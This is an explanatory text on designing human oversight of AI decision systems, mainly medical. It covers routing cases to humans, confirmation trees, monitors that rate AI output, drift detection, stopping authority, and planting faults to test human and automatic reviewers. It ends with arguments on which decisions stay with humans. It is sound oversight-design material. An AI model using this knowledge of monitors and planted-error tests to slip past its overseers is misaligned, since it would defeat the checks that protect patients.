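A small loss of skill can make the doctor's oversight harmful. In the earlier example, the software was wrong 5% of the time. She corrected 60% of its errors and wrongly overrode 3% of its correct outputs, so out of 10,000 decisions she corrected 300 errors and added 285. If she then corrects only 50% of the software's errors, she corrects 250 and still adds 285. The hospital would now have fewer errors without her check, yet nothing visible has changed, because she still reviews every scan and sometimes overrides the software.

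The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then used AI for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

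Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they performed colonoscopies without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study was observational. Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so other changes over those months could have caused the fall. For example, the centres became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the three months before and 1,382 in the three months after, 734 of them with AI. Doctors with less time for each patient may find fewer adenomas even if their skills have not changed.

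The results with AI add to the doubt. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, but in the Polish centres the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have reduced detection in both groups. The doctors' own searching may also have deteriorated so much that the AI made up for only part of the decline. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

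Even if AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. She may still have the skill but have become used to waiting for the software to draw a box around anything suspicious. A hospital would want to know which happened, because lost attention might return as soon as a doctor knew she was working alone, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

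How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often the doctor has to work unaided. If a centre's detection rate rises from 28% to 34% when doctors use AI, but falls to 22% when they don't, the centre finds more adenomas overall than before as long as AI is available for more than half its patients. People accept similar trade-offs elsewhere, as most accountants would be slower at long division than their predecessors were. The trade-off is worse if the human's main job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because the hospital is then relying on the fading skill for safety.

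Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to judge each case before they see the AI's answer might protect their skills. The technique didn't improve accuracy in their experiment, and they note that it would take more of doctors' time. A hospital could still have a reason to use it, because a one-day test wouldn't show whether it protects skills.

A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect skills that trainees never learned, because a doctor who has used AI since her first day has no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would instead have to compare her unaided work with that of doctors who trained without AI, and there will be fewer of those doctors every year.

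## How to design the points at which a human steps in

An oversight point is a defined moment in a process when a named person can check, change or stop what the AI contributes. To create one for its brain-scan software, a hospital has to decide which scans a radiologist reads, whether she sees the software's result before or after she forms her own view, and what else is on her screen. It also has to decide who looks for faults that no single scan reveals, and what anyone can do about them. These choices affect how many of the AI's errors the radiologist corrects and how many of its correct results she overrides.

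### Routing by confidence

Many systems choose cases by confidence-based routing. The AI gives each of its answers a confidence score, and the system accepts the answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. This saves her time, but it raises accuracy only if she does better than the AI on the cases she receives:

*gain = share of cases sent × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)*

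Suppose a system refers one case in five to a doctor. If she gets 80% of those cases right and the AI would have gotten 60% right, overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the best rule for routing questions between people and a model raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and more than 420 members of the public answered questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. On the 952 test questions used for routing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone.

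The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The rule found hardly any of these questions, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Low confidence also did not mean that a person would do better. The questions on which the model was least confident were hard for people too. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly, and unaided people answered 28.4%. People's accuracy rose to 38.3% after they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, but they improved mostly on questions the model had already got right.

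The participants were not experts, and the experiment was far too small to confirm a difference of 0.4 points. Confidence was more useful in Tombach and colleagues' study of German brain scans, where 73 additional readings of low-confidence results caught three missed bleeds. Among scans the software had cleared, a random 73 would probably have contained one at most. A hospital can find out whether sending such cases to its doctors would help by checking whether they beat the software on similar past cases.

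### Asking a person about part of a case

A person doesn't have to judge a whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a method they call human dispatching, in which the AI assesses every factor in a decision and a person assesses only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking her about one factor is:

*value of asking = (effect of her judgement on the decision)² × variation in her judgement that the AI can't predict*

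Suppose an AI advises a hospital on whether patients are ready to go home, and the doctor has time to look into one factor (the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Effect on the decision | Unpredicted variation | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ability to cope at home | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mood | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The doctor should spend her time on whether the patient can cope at home, because this matters a good deal to the decision and the AI predicts it badly. This holds even though blood tests matter most to the decision and the AI is worst at predicting the doctor's view of the patient's mood.

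The formula leaves out the average difference between the AI's ratings and the doctor's. If the AI always rates patients' ability to cope two points too high, the hospital can subtract two points without asking anyone. The hospital needs the doctor if the AI gives nearly every patient the same rating while hers vary.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects. When they predicted a paper's average score out of ten from the AI's assessments alone, they were off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects (whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance) cut the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. Their predictions were clearly worse when they chose the aspects on which they expected the AI and the reviewers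 to disagree most.

This test used human judgements that a language model extracted from old reviews, and no reviewer took part. Tan and colleagues warn that the results are probably optimistic. They also did not test any decision similar to a medical one.

The method never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it and the formula gives almost no value to a factor that hardly ever varies. This flaw would matter more in a hospital than at a conference, since signs that a patient faces violence at home could drop out of a discharge decision for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend a fixed list of factors that a person always assesses. Adding ethics to the list required one more question per paper and barely changed the predictions. They also recommend that people review a random sample of cases in full, because otherwise nobody would notice the AI's mistakes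 on the factors left to it.

### Escalating until the error rate is acceptable

An institution can also start from the error rate it is willing to accept and work back to the cases that a person must decide. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, do this with a method called CARE (calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation). If the institution accepts errors in 5% of cases, CARE works as follows:

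1. It corrects the AI's answer in the light of people's answers to similar past cases.
2. It calculates how confident the corrected answer must be if the AI and the people together are to be wrong at most 5% of the time.
3. It sends a person the cases that fall short, plus some others from which it can learn a lot.
4. It uses her answers to improve the corrections and, from time to time, to recalculate the threshold.

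In a test on videos of workplace hazards, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a person. A simpler method, which set a threshold but didn't learn from the answers, sent 57.1%.

The 5% guarantee holds only if the person is always right. The experiments met this condition because the "human" answers came from the datasets' answer keys. If real people are wrong about one in ten of the cases they receive, their mistakes could add about 2 percentage points to CARE's error rate and almost 6 to the simpler method's. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which may stop being true when a hospital buys a different scanner.

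The 5% limit is also an average. A system could meet it with an error rate of 3% in a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients and 23% in everyone else. Missed bleeds and false alarms also count equally toward the limit. A hospital should therefore set separate limits for misses and false alarms, and check both for each group of patients.

### Independent judgements and a tie-break

A doctor who disagrees with AI advice has to decide whether to trust the AI or herself, and people are bad at this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement that spares her this choice, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they don't, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

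Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, on topics including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tie-break in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

If everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

*accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah*

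Here *h* is each person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the terms are 0.72, 0.064 and 0.144, which add up to 92.8%. The first person and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, so 100 cases take 126 human judgements.

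With the AI still at 90%, the result depends heavily on the people:

| Each person's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Cases needing a tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 30% |
| 80% | 92.8% | 26% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 18% |

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree does worse than the AI alone when people are right less than 75% of the time. This follows from the earlier formula for errors corrected and errors added. On a yes-or-no question, the tree overrules the AI only if both people disagree with it. If each person is right 80% of the time, together they correct 64% of the AI's errors and overrule 4% of its correct answers, a ratio of 16. One person who ignored the AI and used her own judgement would correct 80% and overrule 20%, a ratio of 4. Because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, the ratio must be above 9 to improve on it, so two such people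 improve the results and one makes them worse. If the AI were right 99% of the time, each person would have to be right about 91% of the time for the tree to help.

Real errors are not independent, because a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. This is the tree's main weakness. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who received the same wrong answer as advice stuck to their own correct one 80% of the time. Applied to 100 typical cases, the averages that Berger and colleagues report give roughly these results:

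| Type of disagreement | Cases | Decided correctly with AI advice | Decided correctly by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |

The tree is more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. If these differences in accuracy stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was wrong in nearly half of cases.

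It therefore protects poorly against a serious malfunction but makes one easier to notice. If people are 80% accurate and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the formula implies that they will disagree in 44% of cases instead of 26%. A manager could see that increase within days. When people see the advice first, some go along with it, so overrides rise less.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaks in these datasets by pairing answers that people had given alone. A doctor who knows that two earlier judgements conflict might behave differently. Some of the tree's advantage may also come from the additional human work. However, an earlier analysis, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

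How well the tree works depends heavily on who the second person is. People with low, middling and high accuracy all did better on average in the tree than with AI advice, but all did worse if the tie-breaker was one of the least accurate. A hospital should therefore give this job to its best doctors, who would see only the disputed cases. Having one doctor judge first and then look at the advice did not improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, so it is not a substitute.

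### What the overseer sees

When one person has to judge the advice, the information on her screen may help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can miss a fault because the warning signs never reach her, she doesn't notice them, or she misreads them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an additional warning sign in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. One group also received a nudge, which combined a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests with a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from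 three language models of different families.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a substantial effect for such a simple intervention, although the interval includes very small improvements. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one worked. The rating for each case seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure can make doctors trust the AI in cases where it is wrong.

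The traffic light amounts to a second opinion from other AI models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) applies the same idea to software that looks for brain bleeds. A set of separate models examines each scan and grades how much confidence the software's result deserves. The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans and found that the grades could guide actions such as accepting a result or looking again. The monitor needs no access to the software's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product. This is a promising answer to the problem that Xu and colleagues found, because other models can expose an error that the first made with high confidence, though not one that all the models make.

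Many designers would rather show why the AI gave its answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of such explanations, in which people chose between two options. People who received AI advice with an explanation did much better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.9 points.

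Even this may overstate the effect. In the studies with a low risk of bias, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag also found no clear difference between explanations that list the factors behind an answer, those that show what would have changed it and those that present similar past cases. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, explanations didn't make dermatologists more accurate than plain AI advice did, whereas the tree added 3 points.

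A court may need explanations so that defendants can dispute its decisions. But an institution that relies on explanations to guard against the AI's errors needs evidence from its own system that they help people catch those errors.

### Three layers of oversight

Some faults are invisible to the person who decides each case, however good her screen is. Suppose the share of brain bleeds that the software misses rises from 6% to 15% after a hospital group changes its scanners. A radiologist who sees 20 bleeds a month would expect about one miss a month before the change and three after it. Even before the change, she would have had three or more misses in roughly one month out of nine, so she has little reason to suspect a fault. The hospital group, with 600 bleeds a month, would see misses rise from about 36 to 90.

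A gradual change of this kind is called drift. To catch it, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist on duty | One scan and the software's result | Override the result, ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, developers | Error patterns over weeks or months | Retrain the software, restrict its use or suspend it |
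| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, incident reports, patients' claims | Demand changes, withdraw approval |

People in the systemic layer can also find out whether errors are more common in one group of patients, which nobody can tell from a single scan. But the overall error rate can stay the same while the software gets better at detecting large bleeds and worse at detecting small ones, so they could miss the change. They also need somebody to establish which results were wrong. If the software wrongly cleared a scan that nobody read, they may learn of the error only when the patient comes back.

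Each layer therefore depends on the others for information. A radiologist who notices two odd misses on the same scanner should be able to tell the safety staff easily, and they should tell her what they find. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on such relationships between people more than most rules reflect. Professionals learn to spot errors by discussing cases with colleagues and developers, and she fears that confident AI advice will make them ask one another less often. Her paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure this effect, but having a colleague break ties would at least keep some of those conversations going.

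With several overseers, each can also more easily assume that another is dealing with a problem. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring system, they found this risk with two officially appointed overseers. A plan should therefore give each task to one named role.

Overseers in the systemic layer can also decide when closer checking is necessary, such as when a system is updated. In air traffic control, a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. A recent failure may also justify closer checking, since Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that earlier errors by autonomous AI agents helped predict later ones.

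### Time, authority and a fallback

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a system, but this power is little use if they have no time to decide whether to use it. The rule for sending cases to people therefore has to match the number of people available. Suppose a doctor can review 12 cases an hour and the system normally sends her 10. On a busy evening, it sends 15 an hour. After four hours, 12 cases are waiting, so a new patient waits an hour for review.

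*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the people who check AI agents inside AI companies, suggests measuring delays in three parts: from the AI's action to the warning, from the warning to the review, and from the review to the remedy. A hospital could do the same. If most of the delay comes before the review, the hospital needs more reviewers or fewer warnings. If most of it comes afterwards, the reviewer is probably waiting for somebody with the authority to act.

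Who has the authority to step in should depend on how many patients the intervention affects. A radiologist needs to be able to override a single result without asking permission. Switching the software off for everybody affects many more patients, so a hospital might give that power to the senior doctor on each shift and require a safety officer to approve switching it on again. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because a needless stop usually slows work for only a few hours.

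This holds only if the work can continue without the AI. Many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough for every aircraft to land safely. People with diabetes who use automatic insulin pumps can suspend the automation and set their own doses. Hospitals usually fall back on people, who may no longer be there. The Swedish breast screening trial reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A programme that cut its staff to match would have almost 80% more reading to do on the day it switched the software off. It would have to keep some spare capacity or decide in advance which screenings to postpone. Regular shifts without the software would show whether the fallback works and give doctors practice at reading unaided.

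### Testing oversight with planted errors

An institution can test whether overseers catch the AI's errors by planting some. Airports do this with baggage screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies do the same and measure the share of planted faults that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. If monitors catch 80% of the faults and reviewers catch half of the rest, 10% escape. According to the proposal, no company has published such a test of its reviewers.

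Unlike an experiment on a separate day, planted errors test overseers during normal work, when they are tired and busy. They also show where errors get through. If radiologists catch 90% of the planted errors by day and 60% at night, the hospital probably has a staffing problem at night.

A useful test of overseers needs many planted errors. If they catch 80% of 40 planted errors, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 if they catch 80% of 250. A hospital that plants five a week would reach 250 in about a year. The planted errors should resemble the ones the software really makes, since radiologists could easily learn to spot crude fakes. The hospital should also check how often radiologists override correct results, or it will reward those who distrust everything.

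Planting errors in live work also carries risks. A fake case takes time from a real patient, and a planted result that stays in the records could lead to treatment. The hospital should therefore use old scans under invented names, reveal each one as soon as the radiologist has recorded her finding, and stop planting them when the queue is long. It should also tell staff that the tests exist, and use the results to improve the system before using them to judge individuals, because radiologists who are judged on the tests have a reason to look for fake cases instead of real bleeds.

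### An oversight plan for brain scans

Gaube and colleagues include a completed template for software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The plan below uses the template's three layers and adds an adapted version of the tree, with figures from the German scans.

A radiologist reads every scan and records her finding before she opens the software's result. If she sees a bleed, the hospital treats the scan as showing one, whatever the software found. If she sees none and the software flags one, a senior radiologist reads the scan without knowing either result. In the original tree, the second reader would also settle cases where only the first radiologist sees a bleed. Removing that step makes sense because a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm.

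In the German data, the software raised 101 false alarms and found 12 bleeds that the original reports had missed or left out. If the reports had no false alarms of their own, the senior radiologist would have received 113 of the 2,960 scans, or fewer than 4%. That share is far below the 22% to 49% in Berger and colleagues' datasets, because the radiologists and the software were both accurate. The hospital would pay for about eight fruitless readings per bleed found if she recognised all 12 bleeds, and about 18 if she recognised only half.

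| Design choice | What the hospital does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One radiologist reads every scan, and a senior radiologist reads those that only the software flags | Head of radiology |
| Order | Both record a finding before they see the software's result | The two radiologists |
| Information | The screen then shows the suspected area, how often such flags are false, and a separate monitor's rating | Imaging IT lead |
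| Time | The second reading takes place within 10 minutes, or the treating doctor decides with both results in front of her | Senior doctor on shift |
| Drift | Staff count misses and disagreements every month, by scanner and patient group, and investigate if the software misses 12 of the last 100 bleeds | Clinical safety officer |
| Authority | Any radiologist can override a result, and the senior doctor on shift can switch the software off | Medical director |
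| Fallback | Radiologists read scans in order of clinical urgency, and practise this one shift a month | Head of radiology |
| Planted errors | Staff add five old scans a week with wrong results, some flagged and some cleared | Clinical safety officer |
| Compliance | The hospital reports serious failures to the manufacturer and the regulator, and commissions a yearly audit | Compliance officer |

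The limit of 12 misses is based on the software's record of missing about 6 of every 100 bleeds. If that rate had not changed, only about one in 60 batches of 100 bleeds would have 12 or more misses, so the limit would seldom trigger a needless investigation. The 10-minute limit is a guess that the hospital would have to adjust.

The plan's aim of reading suspicious scans first conflicts with its aim of keeping the first reading fully independent. The software moves suspicious scans to the top of the list, so the first radiologist can guess that a scan near the top has been flagged. The hospital should probably accept this, because finding bleeds hours earlier is worth more than a perfectly independent first reading. The hospital can protect the second reading by mixing a few undisputed scans into the senior radiologist's list.

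The plan also saves no reading time, since a radiologist still looks at every scan. A hospital with too few radiologists might let the software clear some scans by itself, but then nobody would catch the bleeds it missed on those scans.

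## Which decisions should stay with a human

A reserved decision is one that law or ethics assigns to a human however accurate the AI is, so the case for reserving it can't depend on the human being better at it. In the oversight plan for brain scans, by contrast, a radiologist reads every scan because she and the software together find more bleeds than either would alone. That reason would no longer hold if the software improved until she added more errors than she corrected.

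### Approving every decision without controlling any

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates on autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its results must be traceable to a person who understands the system and is answerable for it (tracing).

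A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change when the relevant facts or moral reasons changed. If an officer relies on software to find out whether children are at a target, the software has to report children if they are there and none if they aren't, and the attack has to stop if the report gives the officer a reason to stop it. A run of correct answers doesn't prove that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

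Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to be there when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to make sensible decisions when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. In the same way, a commander can be responsible for an attack because she sent out a weapon she knew to be unreliable.

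A person can approve every decision and still lack this kind of control. Suppose a welfare agency's software recommends whose disability payments to stop, and an official approves all 200 recommendations she receives each day. The software treats a missed medical assessment as a sign of recovery, although some claimants missed theirs because they were in hospital. The official would never stop payments to someone who was too ill to attend, but the software makes the same recommendation whatever the reason for the absence, so it fails the tracking condition.

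The arrangement fails the tracing condition too. The developers know the software can't access hospital records, but they assume the official checks them. The official, who knows she is responsible for each decision, believes the software has already checked them. The agency can truthfully say that a human makes every decision, but nobody both understands the system's limits and feels responsible for its results.

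*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how operators can gradually lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree while keeping formal responsibility. An organisation turns the principle of human control into logs, checklists and confirmation prompts, which may document control without supporting anyone's judgement.

A person can also have meaningful control without approving each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because a person can control something from a distance in time and space. The Phalanx gun, which Saxton (2026) describes in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, defends warships against missiles that leave two or three seconds to react. In automatic mode it fires without anyone's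 approval, but the crew switches it on only when necessary. Whether this gives the crew enough control depends partly on how well they understand the gun, which will also fire at a manned aircraft that strays into its range.

The two conditions for meaningful human control don't specify whose reasons a system should respond to, or how reliably, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. Meeting the conditions also doesn't make a decision right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is guilty. An institution therefore needs further arguments to determine which decisions a human should make personally.

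### Someone has to answer for the decision

The most familiar argument for a reserved decision is about responsibility:

1. If a decision seriously harms someone, a person must be able to answer for it by explaining it, accepting blame if it was wrong and helping to put it right.
2. An AI can't answer in this sense. It can produce an explanation, but blaming or punishing it achieves nothing.
3. A person can answer only for what she understood and could have changed.
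4. If an AI makes the decision, no person understood it and could have changed it.
5. Therefore a human must make the decision.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The usual reply to the responsibility gap applies here too. A hospital manager who chose the software can answer for its use even if she never saw the patient, and the tracing condition allows this.

Adding a human to each case can make the problem worse. An official who signs 200 recommendations a day doesn't understand what she is signing, so she can't properly answer for it, though she will probably get the blame. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) also warns of "moral outsourcing", in which military decision-makers under stress leave ethical responsibility to an AI that seems objective. A signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone feels responsible for the decision.

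However, the manager can explain only why the hospital uses software that is wrong in 2% of cases, not why it was wrong about a particular man. His family might accept this, as many people accept that a good drug has rare side effects. A man in prison shouldn't have to accept it, because a court that punishes him owes him reasons that concern his own conduct. The argument therefore supports a human decision in each case only if the people affected are owed such reasons and a human can give them. In other cases, it supports having an identifiable person choose the system and its rules.

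### Judges who could stand in the dock

The second argument would hold even if an AI could explain its verdicts perfectly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should be judged by those who could one day stand in their place. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

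1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A juror could become a defendant, but an AI can't, because it has no liberty to lose.
3. An AI's verdict therefore lacks something that a jury's verdict has, however accurate it is.
4. When a court condemns someone, this matters enough to outweigh greater accuracy.
5. Therefore humans should keep the decision.

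A juror who thinks "that could have been me" has a personal reason to take doubts about the evidence seriously. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that role-reversibility also makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

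Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes the most direct objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way. If role-reversibility matters because it discourages cruelty, for example, an elected parliament could forbid AI judges to impose cruel sentences. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own decisions to stay decent, but that doesn't mean AI judges would.

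Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that they value role-reversibility partly for what they call a deontic reason, one based on what people owe each other. That reason would apply even if machines did better by every measure of welfare. The objection is therefore irrelevant to anyone who shares this view, but others will still ask what a defendant gains from a less accurate judge.

In practice, many human judges are not very vulnerable to the judgments they make either. A wealthy judge of sixty who sentences a teenager for burglary is unlikely ever to face that charge. A randomly selected jury comes closer to the ideal of judgment by people who could face the same charge. Relying on human mercy has a similar problem, because leniency can go mainly to some groups, as Albright found when decision-makers departed from bail recommendations.

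### The case for a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human make the decision. He concludes that such a right isn't justified by accuracy, a person's interest in taking part, the need for individual reasons or wider effects on society. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require the system to respect due process, privacy and equality.

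Huq argues that adding a human can make the results worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

A right to appeal to a human carries a risk even though only people whom the machine had refused would use it. Huq points out that wealth and education may determine which of them appeal. A human official could then give housing to a persuasive applicant who doesn't qualify, and someone who does qualify would go without. This objection is strong where benefits are scarce, but weaker where the agency has enough for everybody and most needs to correct wrongful refusals.

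Huq also examines the complaint that algorithms judge people by group statistics. Suppose 95% of people who share a certain man's profile evade tax. A court that convicted him on this evidence would give him no reason to pay, because the evidence would be the same whether he paid or not. This is a good argument for requiring evidence of what he did, but it doesn't show that a human must decide, because an AI could examine his bank records as well as a human could.

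Huq disagrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson less than it seems, since all three would leave many criminal verdicts to humans. Huq would not use machines where a decision requires moral judgement or where there is no suitable outcome to predict. He thinks this rules them out for many matters that now go to trial, but not for welfare decisions, hiring, bail or predictive judgements in sentencing.

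Huq wrote about tools that predict outcomes from past data, but current language models can also discuss guilt and mercy fluently. A limit based on what machines can't do will weaken as they improve. Role-reversibility doesn't depend on their abilities, so it may last longer, but it applies to fewer decisions. A doctor who diagnoses a patient isn't condemning her, so it hardly matters whether the doctor could catch the same disease.

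### Errors that nobody can undo

The third argument is about safety, and it applies to medicine and war as well as to courts:

1. Any AI system may have a fault that its developers and testers missed.
2. One system can decide thousands of cases, so a single fault can harm many people before anyone notices.
3. If the harm is irreversible, discovering the fault afterwards doesn't help those people.
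4. A safeguard is useful only if the same fault doesn't disable it.
5. A person with her own information and the power to stop the system can be such a safeguard.
6. Therefore a human should have that power.

The size of the danger depends on how quickly somebody stops the system:

*additional errors = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days until someone stops it*

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a fault raises its error rate from 2% to 20%. It makes 180 extra errors if someone stops it after a day, and 5,400 if it runs for 30 days. A doctor who makes 20 decisions a day and has the same rise in error rate would make 108 extra errors in those 30 days.

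The fifth premise is often false in practice. A person who sees only what the system shows her isn't independent of it. Few of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment noticed when the AI began to fail. A separate program that watches for sudden changes in the results could be quicker and more reliable. Unnecessary stops also do harm. If the Phalanx gun had to wait for permission to fire, the missile would usually arrive first.

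These objections mean that a human needs separate information, enough time and a safe way to stop. This argument doesn't require a human to decide each case, except where a single decision could cause irreversible harm on a huge scale. For example, people would discover a mistaken nuclear launch too late to stop it, so a human must check the decision before it takes effect.

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. The computer was not an AI in today's sense, but the case shows the value of checking a system's warning against knowledge from outside it. Even an accurate system's alarms can be mostly false when real attacks are so rare. If a system raised a false alarm once in 20 years and a real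 attack came once in 1,000 years, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

### When keeping the doctor costs lives

The opposing argument starts from the people who suffer if the human makes the decision worse:

1. For some critical decisions, an AI alone makes fewer serious errors than a human with AI.
2. Each additional error harms a real person.
3. The human's involvement gives the people affected nothing that makes up for this.
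4. Therefore an institution that insists on the human does wrong.

Suppose an AI alone makes serious errors in 4% of diagnoses, and doctors using the AI make them in 6%. Among 100,000 patients, keeping the doctors involved would lead to 2,000 additional serious errors. If one in 20 of these is fatal, 100 more people would die. Their families could reasonably ask what justified those deaths, and the fact that a human made the decision would be a weak justification. On this view, a hospital has a duty to remove doctors from such decisions, just as it has a duty to stop using an inferior drug.

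The question of which medical decisions should stay with a human became a public dispute among doctors in August 2026, when JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that AI alone is likely to become better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five tasks that don't require physical procedures: questioning patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also expect human corrections to make the AI's results worse.

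Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which AI outperformed doctors or standard care. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors in 56 difficult cases. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

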